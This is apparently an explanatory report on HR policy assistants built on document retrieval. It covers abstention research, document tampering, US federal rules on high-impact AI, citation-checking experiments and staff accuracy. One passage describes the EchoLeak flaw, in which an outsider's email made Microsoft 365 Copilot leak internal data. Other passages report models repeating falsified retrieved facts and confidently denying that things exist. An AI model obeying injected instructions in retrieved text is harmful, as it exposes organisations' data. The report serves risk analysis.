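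Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The writing model received the top 20 passages, and among those the original search found 58.5% of the relevant passages, while the three trained variants found between 48% and 51%. This comparison favours the original, because the researchers picked the relevant passages from its results. So the "retrieval improvements" in the title hold for the top of the list but not for everything the model read. Three hundred questions are also probably too few to establish a difference of two or three points.

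The paper also claims that better search sometimes led to "more confident hallucinations" when the right document was missing. It gives examples but doesn't measure confidence. The examples are still useful to an employer with staff in several countries, because its leave policies probably share most of their wording. A specialist on Turkey who reviewed some answers found a similar mix-up in one that first attributed risk tiers to both the EU's AI Act and Turkey's AI strategy, but later included the statement that the Turkish strategy doesn't mention them.

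### Questions that the documents don't settle

Sometimes the documents don't contain the right answer. The manual may not cover agency work, or it may leave a decision to the manager's discretion. The assistant should then decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, and the officer can ask someone with the authority to decide.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of search from failures of the model. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if the text allows a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is incorrect. A system can therefore judge the text before anyone knows the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples.

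Section 4.2 on its own would probably pass this test, because it contains a threshold, the question contains the periods of employment, and "yes, 15 months" is a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues count incomplete information as insufficient, but a judge who sees only section 4.2 cannot tell that section 4.7 is missing. A check for sufficient context can catch an assistant that answers a question about parental leave from a page on sick leave, but it is much less reliable at catching a missing exception.

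Joren and colleagues also found that retrieval made models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. All the questions had answers, so some of the drop came from questions that the models could now answer correctly. But when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Using the sufficiency check together with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer led to a 2% to 10% increase in the share of the model's answers that were correct.

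More recent evidence, however, suggests that retrieval can make models more likely to admit that they lack an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features added after the models' training and after the date of the searchable documents. On average, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of these 300 questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Because the documents did not contain the answers, these results are more relevant to a gap in a manual than a general fall in abstention is, although a game wiki is very different from HR policy.

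More elaborate search undid some of the gain. When models could ask for up to two more rounds of search, they acknowledged the gap in only 46.4% of cases, and accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the question and reranking the results also made all 12 models tested with that combination less likely to acknowledge a gap. Cheerla's system for company documents uses both techniques. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it acknowledged a gap, so an employer can't count on an upgrade to fix this.

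Many of the failures were denials. When asked about a new type of horse armour, one model said no such item existed. A false denial from a policy assistant could be worse than an invented figure. For example, an employer might introduce a carers' allowance in a circular that nobody has uploaded. If an officer asks about it and the assistant says there is no such allowance, the officer may turn down an employee who is entitled to it. The assistant could justifiably say only that its documents don't mention one.

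Training a model to decline more often can also make it decline questions that it could have answered. One small model trained this way recognised 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Staff using an assistant like that would have to take most of their questions elsewhere.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether the assistant answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model, Gemma, declined 31.9 percentage points less often on neutral evidence when the assistant had already made a confident claim. Another model, gpt-oss, declined 41.3 points more often when the user insisted on a claim, possibly because it could not confirm what the user asked it to. One officer could therefore get an answer and another a refusal, even with the same documents and the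 same case.

### Who can change the documents

Anyone who can edit the assistant's source documents can change its answers. That may be a small policy team or everyone with access to a wiki or shared folder. Someone could alter a threshold for their own benefit, but a well-meaning colleague can do the same damage by uploading a draft. In both cases the citation will be genuine, and a reader who opens it will find the same incorrect rule that the assistant gave.

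Models offer little protection against errors in the passages they retrieve. When Abbas and colleagues put false dates into retrieved passages, the models mostly repeated them. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing that passage with others that contained no answer. Only a refusal counted as correct and, as the title indicates, instructing the models to abstain failed.

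Changes to a staff manual are even harder for the model to detect, because it has no other version of the rules to compare with. If someone changes "12 months" to "9 months" in section 4.2, the new text is just as plausible as the old. The employer has to prevent or detect the change in the document set, by controlling who can edit it and recording who changed what.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, points out that an organisation's own revoked policy passes every check of where it came from, because the organisation did write it. Only checking at retrieval that the policy is still valid would catch this.

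Retrieved text can affect an assistant's actions as well as the facts it reports. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an email whose text caused Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

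The fix closed that route, but the underlying weakness remains, because a language model receives its instructions and the retrieved text in the same prompt and cannot reliably keep them apart. An assistant that searches only approved manuals is less exposed than one that also searches incoming email, since an outsider would first have to get text into the manuals. An employer that puts its policy assistant inside a general office assistant should therefore find out whether questions about leave also trigger a search of the inbox.

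## When does a cited answer become the basis for a decision?

How much harm a wrong answer does depends on what the officer does with it. Suppose she asks about another employee, who joined 7 months ago, has no earlier service and had a child in May 2026. The assistant replies that staff need 12 months' service, so this employee doesn't qualify, and cites section 4.2. It has missed the circular's 6-month threshold, so the employee is in fact entitled to the leave. Any of these things could happen next, roughly in order of how much then depends on the answer:

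1. The officer follows the link, reads section 4.2 and works out the result herself.
2. She adopts the assistant's reading of the rule, that everyone needs 12 months, and applies it to the employee's record.
3. She adopts its conclusion and marks the application as refused.
4. She copies its explanation into the refusal letter.
5. The leave system reads the "no" and closes the application without her.

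An officer who follows the link in an answer is consulting it, while one who lets the leave system close the application is acting on it. An officer who adopts the answer's conclusion is also acting on it, because they have no other reason for the refusal. It is harder to classify an officer who adopts only the answer's interpretation of the policy or its wording.

If she adopts the assistant's reading, she still looks up the start date and counts the months herself. But if the employee asked why the threshold was 12 months, she could only point to the assistant. She has applied the rule but relied on the assistant's answer for what the rule is. For a question of interpretation, such as whether unpaid leave counts as service, the reading alone may determine the outcome.

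An officer who has read both the manual and the circular may still paste in the assistant's explanation because it is well written, as she might from a template, so copied wording doesn't prove that she skipped the check. But it does make it hard to tell afterwards whether she checked. Pasting also turns the assistant's text into the employer's official reason, and the employee who receives the letter may not know that an assistant was involved.

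### Three tests that can disagree

To find out whether an officer consulted an answer or acted on it, an employer could ask whether she opened the source, whether she would have made the same decision without the answer, or what justifies the decision.

The easiest test is whether she opened the source, because software can log that. But the log is weak evidence either way, since she may open section 4.2 and close it unread, or leave it closed because she already knows it by heart.

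Asking whether the decision would have been the same without the assistant gets closer to its real influence, but nobody can observe what the officer would otherwise have done. An employer could estimate the effect over many cases by giving the same files to officers with and without the assistant. For a single refusal, the answer depends on what we assume she would have done instead. She might have searched the intranet and found only section 4.2, or asked a colleague who knew about the circular.

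The justification test concerns the reasons for a decision rather than its causes. It is met if the officer could defend the refusal from the rules and the employee's record, without the assistant's answer. A reviewer can only partly check this from the file, because an officer can base the decision on the answer and then write "section 4.2" in the file without having read that section, much as a model can attach a citation to a claim it wrote from memory.

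The tests give different results in these three cases:

| What the officer does | Did she open the source? | Same decision without the answer? | What supplies the justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads section 4.2 and refuses the employee with 7 months' service; otherwise she would have asked a colleague who knew about the circular | Yes | No | Her own reading of section 4.2 |
| Refuses someone with 3 months' service without opening anything; she knows that this is too short under any rule | No | Yes | The assistant's answer, if that is all she relies on |
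| Opens section 4.2, barely looks at it and copies the assistant's reasons | Yes | Unclear | The assistant's answer |

The officer who reads section 4.2 passes two of the tests and still gets the case wrong. The assistant determined the outcome by pointing her to one rule and not the other, and only the comparison with the colleague's advice shows this. In the case with 3 months' service, the refusal is correct and the assistant makes no difference to the outcome. But an officer who routinely works this way will sooner or later refuse someone who qualifies.

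The justification test seems the most practical way to sort uses of an assistant. An employer can apply it to a planned way of working before any case has gone wrong, and it doesn't depend on guesses about what a colleague would have said. It needs better evidence than a note in the file, though, and passing it doesn't make a decision correct.

### What US federal agencies have to ask

US federal agencies have to apply something close to the justification test. The rule comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. It calls AI high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these interests:

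- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one, so an assistant's answer could qualify even if the officer also relied on something else.

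OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories, three of which cover work in which staff look up rules. The first is handling requests for critical federal services and benefits, including determining whether someone remains eligible. The second is setting the terms or conditions of federal employment, such as pay, promotion, reasonable accommodation, termination and recommendations for discipline. OMB doesn't mention parental leave, but refusing it to a federal employee would probably belong here. The third is preparing or deciding risk assessments about foreign nationals who seek access to the United States, including in asylum cases. An officer who asks an assistant where to find the asylum guidance isn't preparing a risk assessment, but she may be if she pastes the assistant's answer into one.

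An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting for its Chief AI Officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition. The presumption is somewhat circular because it applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is usually the point in dispute. In practice, the subject area triggers the presumption, and the agency then has to examine how staff use the output.

In footnote 27, OMB accepts that AI can be part of the workflow in one of these areas without being high-impact, as long as its output doesn't actually serve as a principal basis for the decision. Agencies can use this to argue that search tools aren't high-impact. But OMB also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't take its assistant out of the category merely by having an officer sign every refusal, and must look at what the officer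 does before signing.

For a high-impact use, the agency has to:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
- monitor performance and adverse effects
- train the staff who interpret the output
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
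- give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration under certain conditions. A Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum binds agencies but gives the public no rights, and it doesn't apply to private employers.

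Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, traces the "principal basis" threshold in the Trump administration's memorandum to the one OMB issued under President Biden in 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, although the Biden version had separate categories for effects on rights and on safety. Friedler contributed to the Biden version.

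### The personnel office's reading

In its 27 August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) addressed what agencies need beyond a signature. The memo concerns hiring, so it applies to policy assistants only by analogy. OPM consulted OMB but presents the assessments as its own views, not official OMB determinations, and OMB's M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. OPM also wants agencies to use more AI in hiring and warns that they may lose efficiency and quality if they don't.

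OPM calls the test "functional, not formal", so an agency must identify what actually provides the justification for a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. If officials in practice approve outputs without independently reviewing the underlying record, the output is a principal basis even though a review nominally took place, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

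One of OPM's examples is software that finds and summarises the documents in a job application. This use stays below the threshold only if the official considers the entire package, including the summary, and justifies the decision from the underlying record. The output also has to identify the documents it is based on. The agency has to confirm through sampling and quality assurance that the software is accurate enough to rely on, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant from consideration.

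This example includes all three tests. The official has to review the record, she would have to reach the same result from the source documents, and the justification has to come from the record and her judgment. OPM's "same result" condition is easier to check than the comparison with a helpful colleague, because a second official can decide the case from the documents without seeing the AI output. The classification still depends on the justification, and the other conditions are mainly evidence of where that justification came from.

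OPM is stricter about recommendations against an applicant. If the official's recorded reasons only restate the AI's and she hasn't verified them against the application, the AI has supplied the justification. By analogy, an officer who pasted the assistant's explanation into a refusal of parental leave would make that use high-impact unless she had checked the rules and the employee's record herself. The agency would need some evidence of that check in the file to rely on it later.

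A policy assistant differs from software that summarises job applications because it supplies the criteria for the decision. In hiring, the agency has already adopted the criteria, and the official can compare the summary with a file of limited size. To review the record fully when using a policy assistant, the officer would need the employee's file and every rule that might apply, but the assistant has shown her only section 4.2. She could read that section carefully, apply it herself and satisfy a narrow version of OPM's test without learning about the circular. A stricter version would also have her search for exceptions and amendments, which could take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

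Some of OPM's other examples are closer to a policy assistant. When AI drafts qualification requirements, OPM wants the agency to validate them against the job's duties before using them, because the agency will later evaluate applicants against them. Similarly, if an HR team has an assistant write a one-page summary of the leave rules, many later decisions may rest on that page. When AI checks a hiring file for missing documents, an official must still make the required certification, even if the AI raises no warning. Likewise, staff can't conclude that a rule has no exceptions just because the assistant's answer doesn't mention any.

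According to OPM, statistics about completed hiring are typically not a principal basis for a decision about a particular person. If the agency later uses them in a decision about an identifiable person, OPM regards that as a distinct use that needs its own assessment. A policy assistant that starts out answering general questions about leave and later supplies reasons for refusing individual requests would seem to need a new assessment too.

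### The same software can move in and out of public view

The classification also determines how much the public can learn about an assistant. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report 20 widespread uses collectively, including searching for agency information with a knowledge retrieval system, so an agency can report this use once even if many offices do it. Other uses need an individual entry with details such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and its supplier. High-impact uses always need an individual entry, and once they are fully deployed, the agency must also answer questions about testing, monitoring, appeals and the other safeguards.

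Suppose a benefits office introduces an assistant for looking up rules and reports it collectively with other tools. A year later, caseworkers are pasting its answers into refusals. The software hasn't changed, but the agency now has a high-impact use that may appear in its public inventory only as a line about search.

OMB partly anticipates this. It counts a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of a use as a "significant modification", and such a change can make an earlier evaluation misleading. Agencies also have to monitor for changes in the context of use. But that duty is one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that the agency still regards as a search tool. A Chief AI Officer can reopen a classification at any time, but someone first has to notice that caseworkers are using the tool differently.

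Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the 2025 inventory at 3,611 individual uses, of which agencies classed 445, or about 12%, as high-impact. These totals exclude the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and probably the search tools that agencies reported collectively. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact that agencies determined were not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party reconstruction of OMB's data, counts these separately from the 445.

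Few of the published entries clearly describe a policy assistant. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* has two likely examples, and the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has two more. For comparison, the table also includes a public chatbot that, according to Air Force Times, Veterans Affairs classifies as high-impact.

| Tool | Purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|
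| DAISI (Labor) | Retrieves and summarises information from internal sources | Not high-impact |
| Prism Ally (Labor) | Answers questions about federal and agency rules on acquisition | On the list of commercial tools, which gives no impact rating |
| Staff search (National Archives) | Suggests answers about matters such as benefits and policies | No rating on the inventory page |
| Assistant for the Case Reference Guide (National Archives, pilot) | Helps staff answer requests for veterans' and personnel records | No rating on the inventory page |
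| VA.gov chatbot (Veterans Affairs) | Helps veterans find information and complete tasks | High-impact |

The public chatbot has a stricter classification than DAISI, even though staff can consult DAISI while they are making a decision. This may be because OMB's category for benefits includes people's ability to apply for them, which a public chatbot can affect directly. DAISI's rating may well be right, but readers of the inventory can't verify it because Labor's description covers what the software does and not what staff do with the summaries.

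FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department used the search argument in July 2026, when it moved its use of a visa database from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The department said that the outputs weren't a principal basis for any decision and that the tool served as an advanced search function for data on visa applicants. Immigration officers use the tool when they screen applications, and it uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It searches information about people, whereas a policy assistant searches rules, so the word "search" covers tools with very different effects on a case.

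Other agencies have relied on the same phrase. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 85% kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. In more than half of these 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's wording is "a principal basis", which is a lower bar, so an agency that applied "the" literally would exclude too many uses from the high-impact category.

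Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine. It probably is easier, but almost any policy assistant that caseworkers use would meet that test, including one that only helped an officer find section 4.2.

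### Should agencies treat search tools lightly?

One argument against applying the full set of federal duties to these assistants is that they replace keyword searches and questions to a colleague, for which agencies don't write impact assessments. *Providing government employees with AI-powered HR guidance and support* describes AskOps, a chatbot that answers government employees' HR questions from internal policy documents. According to the paper, employees previously had to work through complex documents or contact HR, which was slow and produced inconsistent responses, whereas AskOps gives them direct references they can verify. If they do verify them, the assistant is a faster way to find the policy, and the full set of duties would add work without much protection. If those duties delay the official tool, staff may turn to general-purpose chatbots.

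Agencies' capacity also matters. Langevin warns that smaller agencies may struggle to set up even the basic processes that M-25-21 requires. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk mitigation. Agencies may have done this work, but the gaps suggest that many had trouble at least documenting it. Adding every search tool to the high-impact list could leave them less time for systems that score applicants or identify suspects. OMB asks for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

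However, light treatment assumes that staff behave in a certain way, and calling the assistant "search" doesn't show that they do. The assistant may also affect more people than a system that makes a few important decisions, because a missing circular can lead to the same wrongful refusal in many cases. OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when it only informs a decision, and when the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. An employee who gets a refusal letter that correctly quotes section 4.2 has little reason to suspect that a search tool missed the rule that would have helped her.

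Less scrutiny can also leave people with less information to correct a misclassification. FedScoop reported that Customs and Border Protection gave no justification when it removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers, and that it deleted the risk-management details it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the agency had given the least explanation for the decision that needed it most.

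Full safeguards for every lookup would be excessive, so light treatment is reasonable for an assistant that staff actually use to find rules. But an agency can't tell from a classification made at launch how staff use the tool a year later. It could find out by comparing a sample of refusal letters with the answers its assistant gave. OPM includes a similar safeguard in its model wording for classifying a hiring tool, in which the agency commits to reconsider the classification if audits show that its review controls aren't working as documented. An agency that reports its policy assistant only as search may never make such a commitment, so nothing may prompt it to check the letters.

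## Do readers check the citations?

In experiments and on the web, most people open few of the sources that AI answers cite. There seem to be no published figures for staff who use a policy assistant, so this evidence comes from people with less at stake.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the text of the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

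Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five wasn't significant. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the paper's regression supports this only weakly. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but when they were random the gain was 0.27 smaller. The remaining gain of about 0.13 could easily be chance.

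Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check, even if the participant never opened the page. By this measure, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. They had less trust in the answers they checked.

This doesn't show that checking causes distrust, because participants chose which answers to check. Someone who doubts an answer is more likely to look at its source and to give it a low rating. Ding and colleagues started from a theory that predicts this, because it holds that people monitor something less when they trust it more. A vague answer could also cause both the check and the low rating. Checking may have lowered trust in some answers, but trust in later answers didn't fall after a check, even when the citation was random. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers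 would have to decide at random which answers people check.

A larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages. One group saw the answers with references and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, or about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% in Ding and colleagues' regression.

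In Li and Aral's experiment, replacing a good link with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference to trust. But they replaced only one link per answer, so participants who tried a different link wouldn't have noticed. People who saw references spent on average about six seconds longer on each question, which isn't enough to read a source. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations did lower trust compared with relevant ones, perhaps because every citation was random and the web address alone could look wrong. A policy assistant's links nearly all lead to the employer's own documents, so staff would learn very little from glancing at the address.

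### Do sources stop people from accepting wrong answers?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted false answers, which neither of the previous experiments did. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

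| What participants saw | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the answer had no explanation and by about 6 when it had one. They also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers, though that increase wasn't significant on its own. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. A policy assistant normally provides both sources and explanations, and people accepted wrong answers about as often with both (76.9%) as with neither (78.2%).

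These results conflict less with the trust experiments than they seem to. Sources also made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without them. Sources can therefore reassure most people while helping the few who read them to spot a mistake. But they can only help readers spot a mistake if they contain the right answer, and the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues suspect that junk or broken links could make overreliance worse.

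When Theta was wrong, participants usually gave a wrong answer even if they opened a source. They were right 37.0% of the time when they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

Sources would probably help even less in the parental-leave case. A good source on South America contradicts Theta's wrong answer, but section 4.2 appears to confirm "yes, 15 months", so an officer who opens it may become more confident in the wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, found that participants mainly judged an answer by whether sources agreed with it, and treated one agreeing source as enough. Some of those who trusted chatbots most didn't check at all or used the same chatbot to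 check its own answer.

### How often people follow the links

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants clicked on at least one source in 26% of the cases where sources were provided. Click rates varied widely between people. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time. Personal habit seems to matter a lot, so an employer's average click rate could look respectable even if half its officers never opened a source.

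Outside experiments, the rates are much lower. A 2025 analysis by Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, covered 68,879 Google searches made by 900 US adults that March. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

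The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and didn't collect the summaries until April, by which time they could have changed. Some people may also have checked a summary by clicking an ordinary result. Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that people still clicked less on pages with summaries after controlling for the kind of query and differences between users. They caution that this doesn't prove the summaries caused the drop.

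Staff probably check more than 1% of answers. Someone who googles a film's release date has little reason to check the answer, but an HR officer who refuses parental leave has a professional duty to get it right and may have to defend the refusal to the employee. Checking is also easier for her, because she knows the manual and only has to open one or two documents rather than search the web.

The web figures are therefore a poor guide to exactly how often staff check citations. Staff also have reasons to check less than their duties suggest. They have a queue of cases, and the assistant's answers look more official than a web summary because their employer chose both the assistant and its documents.

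The closest thing to a usage log for professionals comes from Asta, a research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket et al., 2026) analyses more than 200,000 queries to Asta's two tools. One of them writes reports with citations, and clicking on a citation opens a card with the supporting excerpt. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common checking was. Reading sources is also part of a researcher's job, and the users who reached a fourth query had chosen to come back.

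At least some of the 55 ordinary staff in Bloomberg's pilot must have tried to open the sources, because users complained about invalid links and about passages they couldn't find in the cited document.

### What a check costs

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent 2.11 minutes on a trivia question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open them. Reading a section of a staff manual and applying it to an employee's record would usually take longer than checking a trivia answer, and searching for exceptions would take even longer.

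Suppose, using invented numbers, that an HR officer needs 8 minutes to find and read a rule herself, but only 1 minute to ask the assistant and read its answer. A quick check, in which she opens the cited section, adds 2 minutes. A full check, in which she also looks for exceptions and newer circulars, adds 6. If 5% of the answers are wrong, assume the quick check catches half of these errors and the full check catches 90%.

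| What the officer does | Minutes per answer | Minutes saved | Wrong answers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 1 | 7 | None |
| Opens the cited section | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| Makes a full check | 7 | 1 | 90% |

If she asks 20 questions a day, the assistant saves her 140 minutes without checks, 100 with quick checks and 20 with full checks. Employers buy these tools largely to save that time, and fully checking every answer would use up most of it. This fits the State Department's survey, in which regular users who saved no time said verifying outputs was one reason.

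The cost of exposing one error depends on the minutes per check *c*, the share of answers that are wrong *p* and the share of wrong answers that the check exposes *d*:

$$\text{minutes per error exposed} = \frac{c}{p \times d}$$

This is 2 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 80 minutes for the quick check and about 133 minutes for the full check. Appeals and corrections after a wrongful refusal of parental leave could easily take longer than that, before counting the harm to the employee. A wrong answer about which form to use for a desk move probably takes less time to fix. So it makes sense to check some answers fully and accept others without checking, provided the officer can tell which is which.

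The officer spends the 6 minutes checking, but an error mostly harms the employee and the employer. If her manager judges her by the number of cases she closes, skipping the check may be the sensible choice for her even when it is bad for everyone else.

More accurate assistants make this problem harder. If only 1% of answers were wrong, a quick check would expose an error once in 200 tries, so staff would spend 400 minutes checking for each error they found. They would reasonably check less. But the remaining errors could be concentrated in questions with exceptions or recent amendments, where an officer used to correct answers would have little warning.

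### What makes a check more likely

This arithmetic suggests that people will check more when a mistake is serious and less when they are short of time. That's plausible, but none of these experiments varied the stakes or imposed a deadline. Both Ding and colleagues and Kim and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, so participants, much like an officer with a long queue, earned nothing extra by reading a source carefully.

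The evidence on expertise is also thin. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, education and familiarity with ChatGPT made no significant difference to how often people checked. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who didn't work in technology. Neither study tested people on their own subject. An experienced HR officer might notice that "15 months" ignores the break between contracts, but she might also not open section 4.2 because she thinks she already knows it.

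People who don't know the subject may judge an answer by how it reads. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they didn't know which had written it.

Showing the exact quotation makes an answer easier to check, and the rise in clicks on Asta's excerpts suggests that people will use them. But in Asta's other tool, which finds papers and summarises why each one is relevant, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same first four queries. Haddad and colleagues think the results page already gave users enough context. A policy assistant that quotes section 4.2 could have the same effect, because the officer could confirm the 12-month rule in seconds and would have less reason to open the manual, where she might have come across section 4.7. The data from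 these tools doesn't compare answers with and without quotations.

The experiments give little evidence that people check more after seeing an error. In Ding and colleagues' study, trust didn't fall after participants looked at a random citation, and in Li and Aral's, it didn't fall after a bad link in the first answer. Many participants may not have noticed anything wrong. Staff sometimes learn of mistakes, for example when payroll sends a case back. They are less likely to hear about a wrongful refusal, because the employee who was refused would first have to suspect a mistake and complain.

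Errors visible in the answer itself make people more cautious. Three of Theta's wrong answers contained contradictions. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but listed the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation. They didn't click on sources significantly more often, so they seem to have caught the mistakes by reading the answers. The parental-leave answer contains no such contradiction, since 8 and 7 months add up to 15.

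## Do staff decide better with an assistant?

An assistant's wrong answer makes things worse only if the officer would otherwise have got the case right. Without the assistant, the HR officer might also have read section 4.2, added 8 months to 7 and granted the leave. Staff using an assistant should therefore be compared with the same staff using whatever they used before, such as the intranet, the manual and each other. Few employers publish figures on how well staff decide with those sources, so most of the evidence comes from public services.

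### How often staff are wrong without one

Canada's Auditor General tested this by telephone. Between February and May 2025, her office put 167 general questions to the contact centres of the Canada Revenue Agency, which handles taxes and some benefits. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these results:

| Subject of the call | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
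|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% |

Agents answered questions about benefits and business tax correctly slightly more than half the time, but their answers were complete only about a third of the time. An agent who leaves out a condition can do the same damage as an assistant that finds one relevant section of a policy but misses another.

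The Canada Revenue Agency disputes how much the 17% shows. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that the figure rests on 50 calls, and that general enquiries make up only about 20% of the calls the agency receives. The agency's own reviewers, who assess more than 100,000 recordings a year, found that agents gave accurate information 92% of the time.

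Both figures could be right, because most callers ask about their own account, which the agent can look up, while general enquiries are about the rules and often depend on the caller's circumstances. Fifty calls is a small sample, but if it was random, the true rate would probably lie between 9% and 30%, which is still very low.

General enquiries are the better comparison for a policy assistant, because staff ask it about rules. But these agents had a caller waiting, and accuracy counted for less than 9% of their performance score. An HR officer who has the manual open and no caller waiting ought to do better.

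Even a poor tool can be right more often than unaided staff on questions they often get wrong. The Auditor General told reporters that the agency's public chatbot, Charlie, was right 33% of the time, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. Charlie did better than the agents did on individual tax, but well below their results on benefits and business tax.

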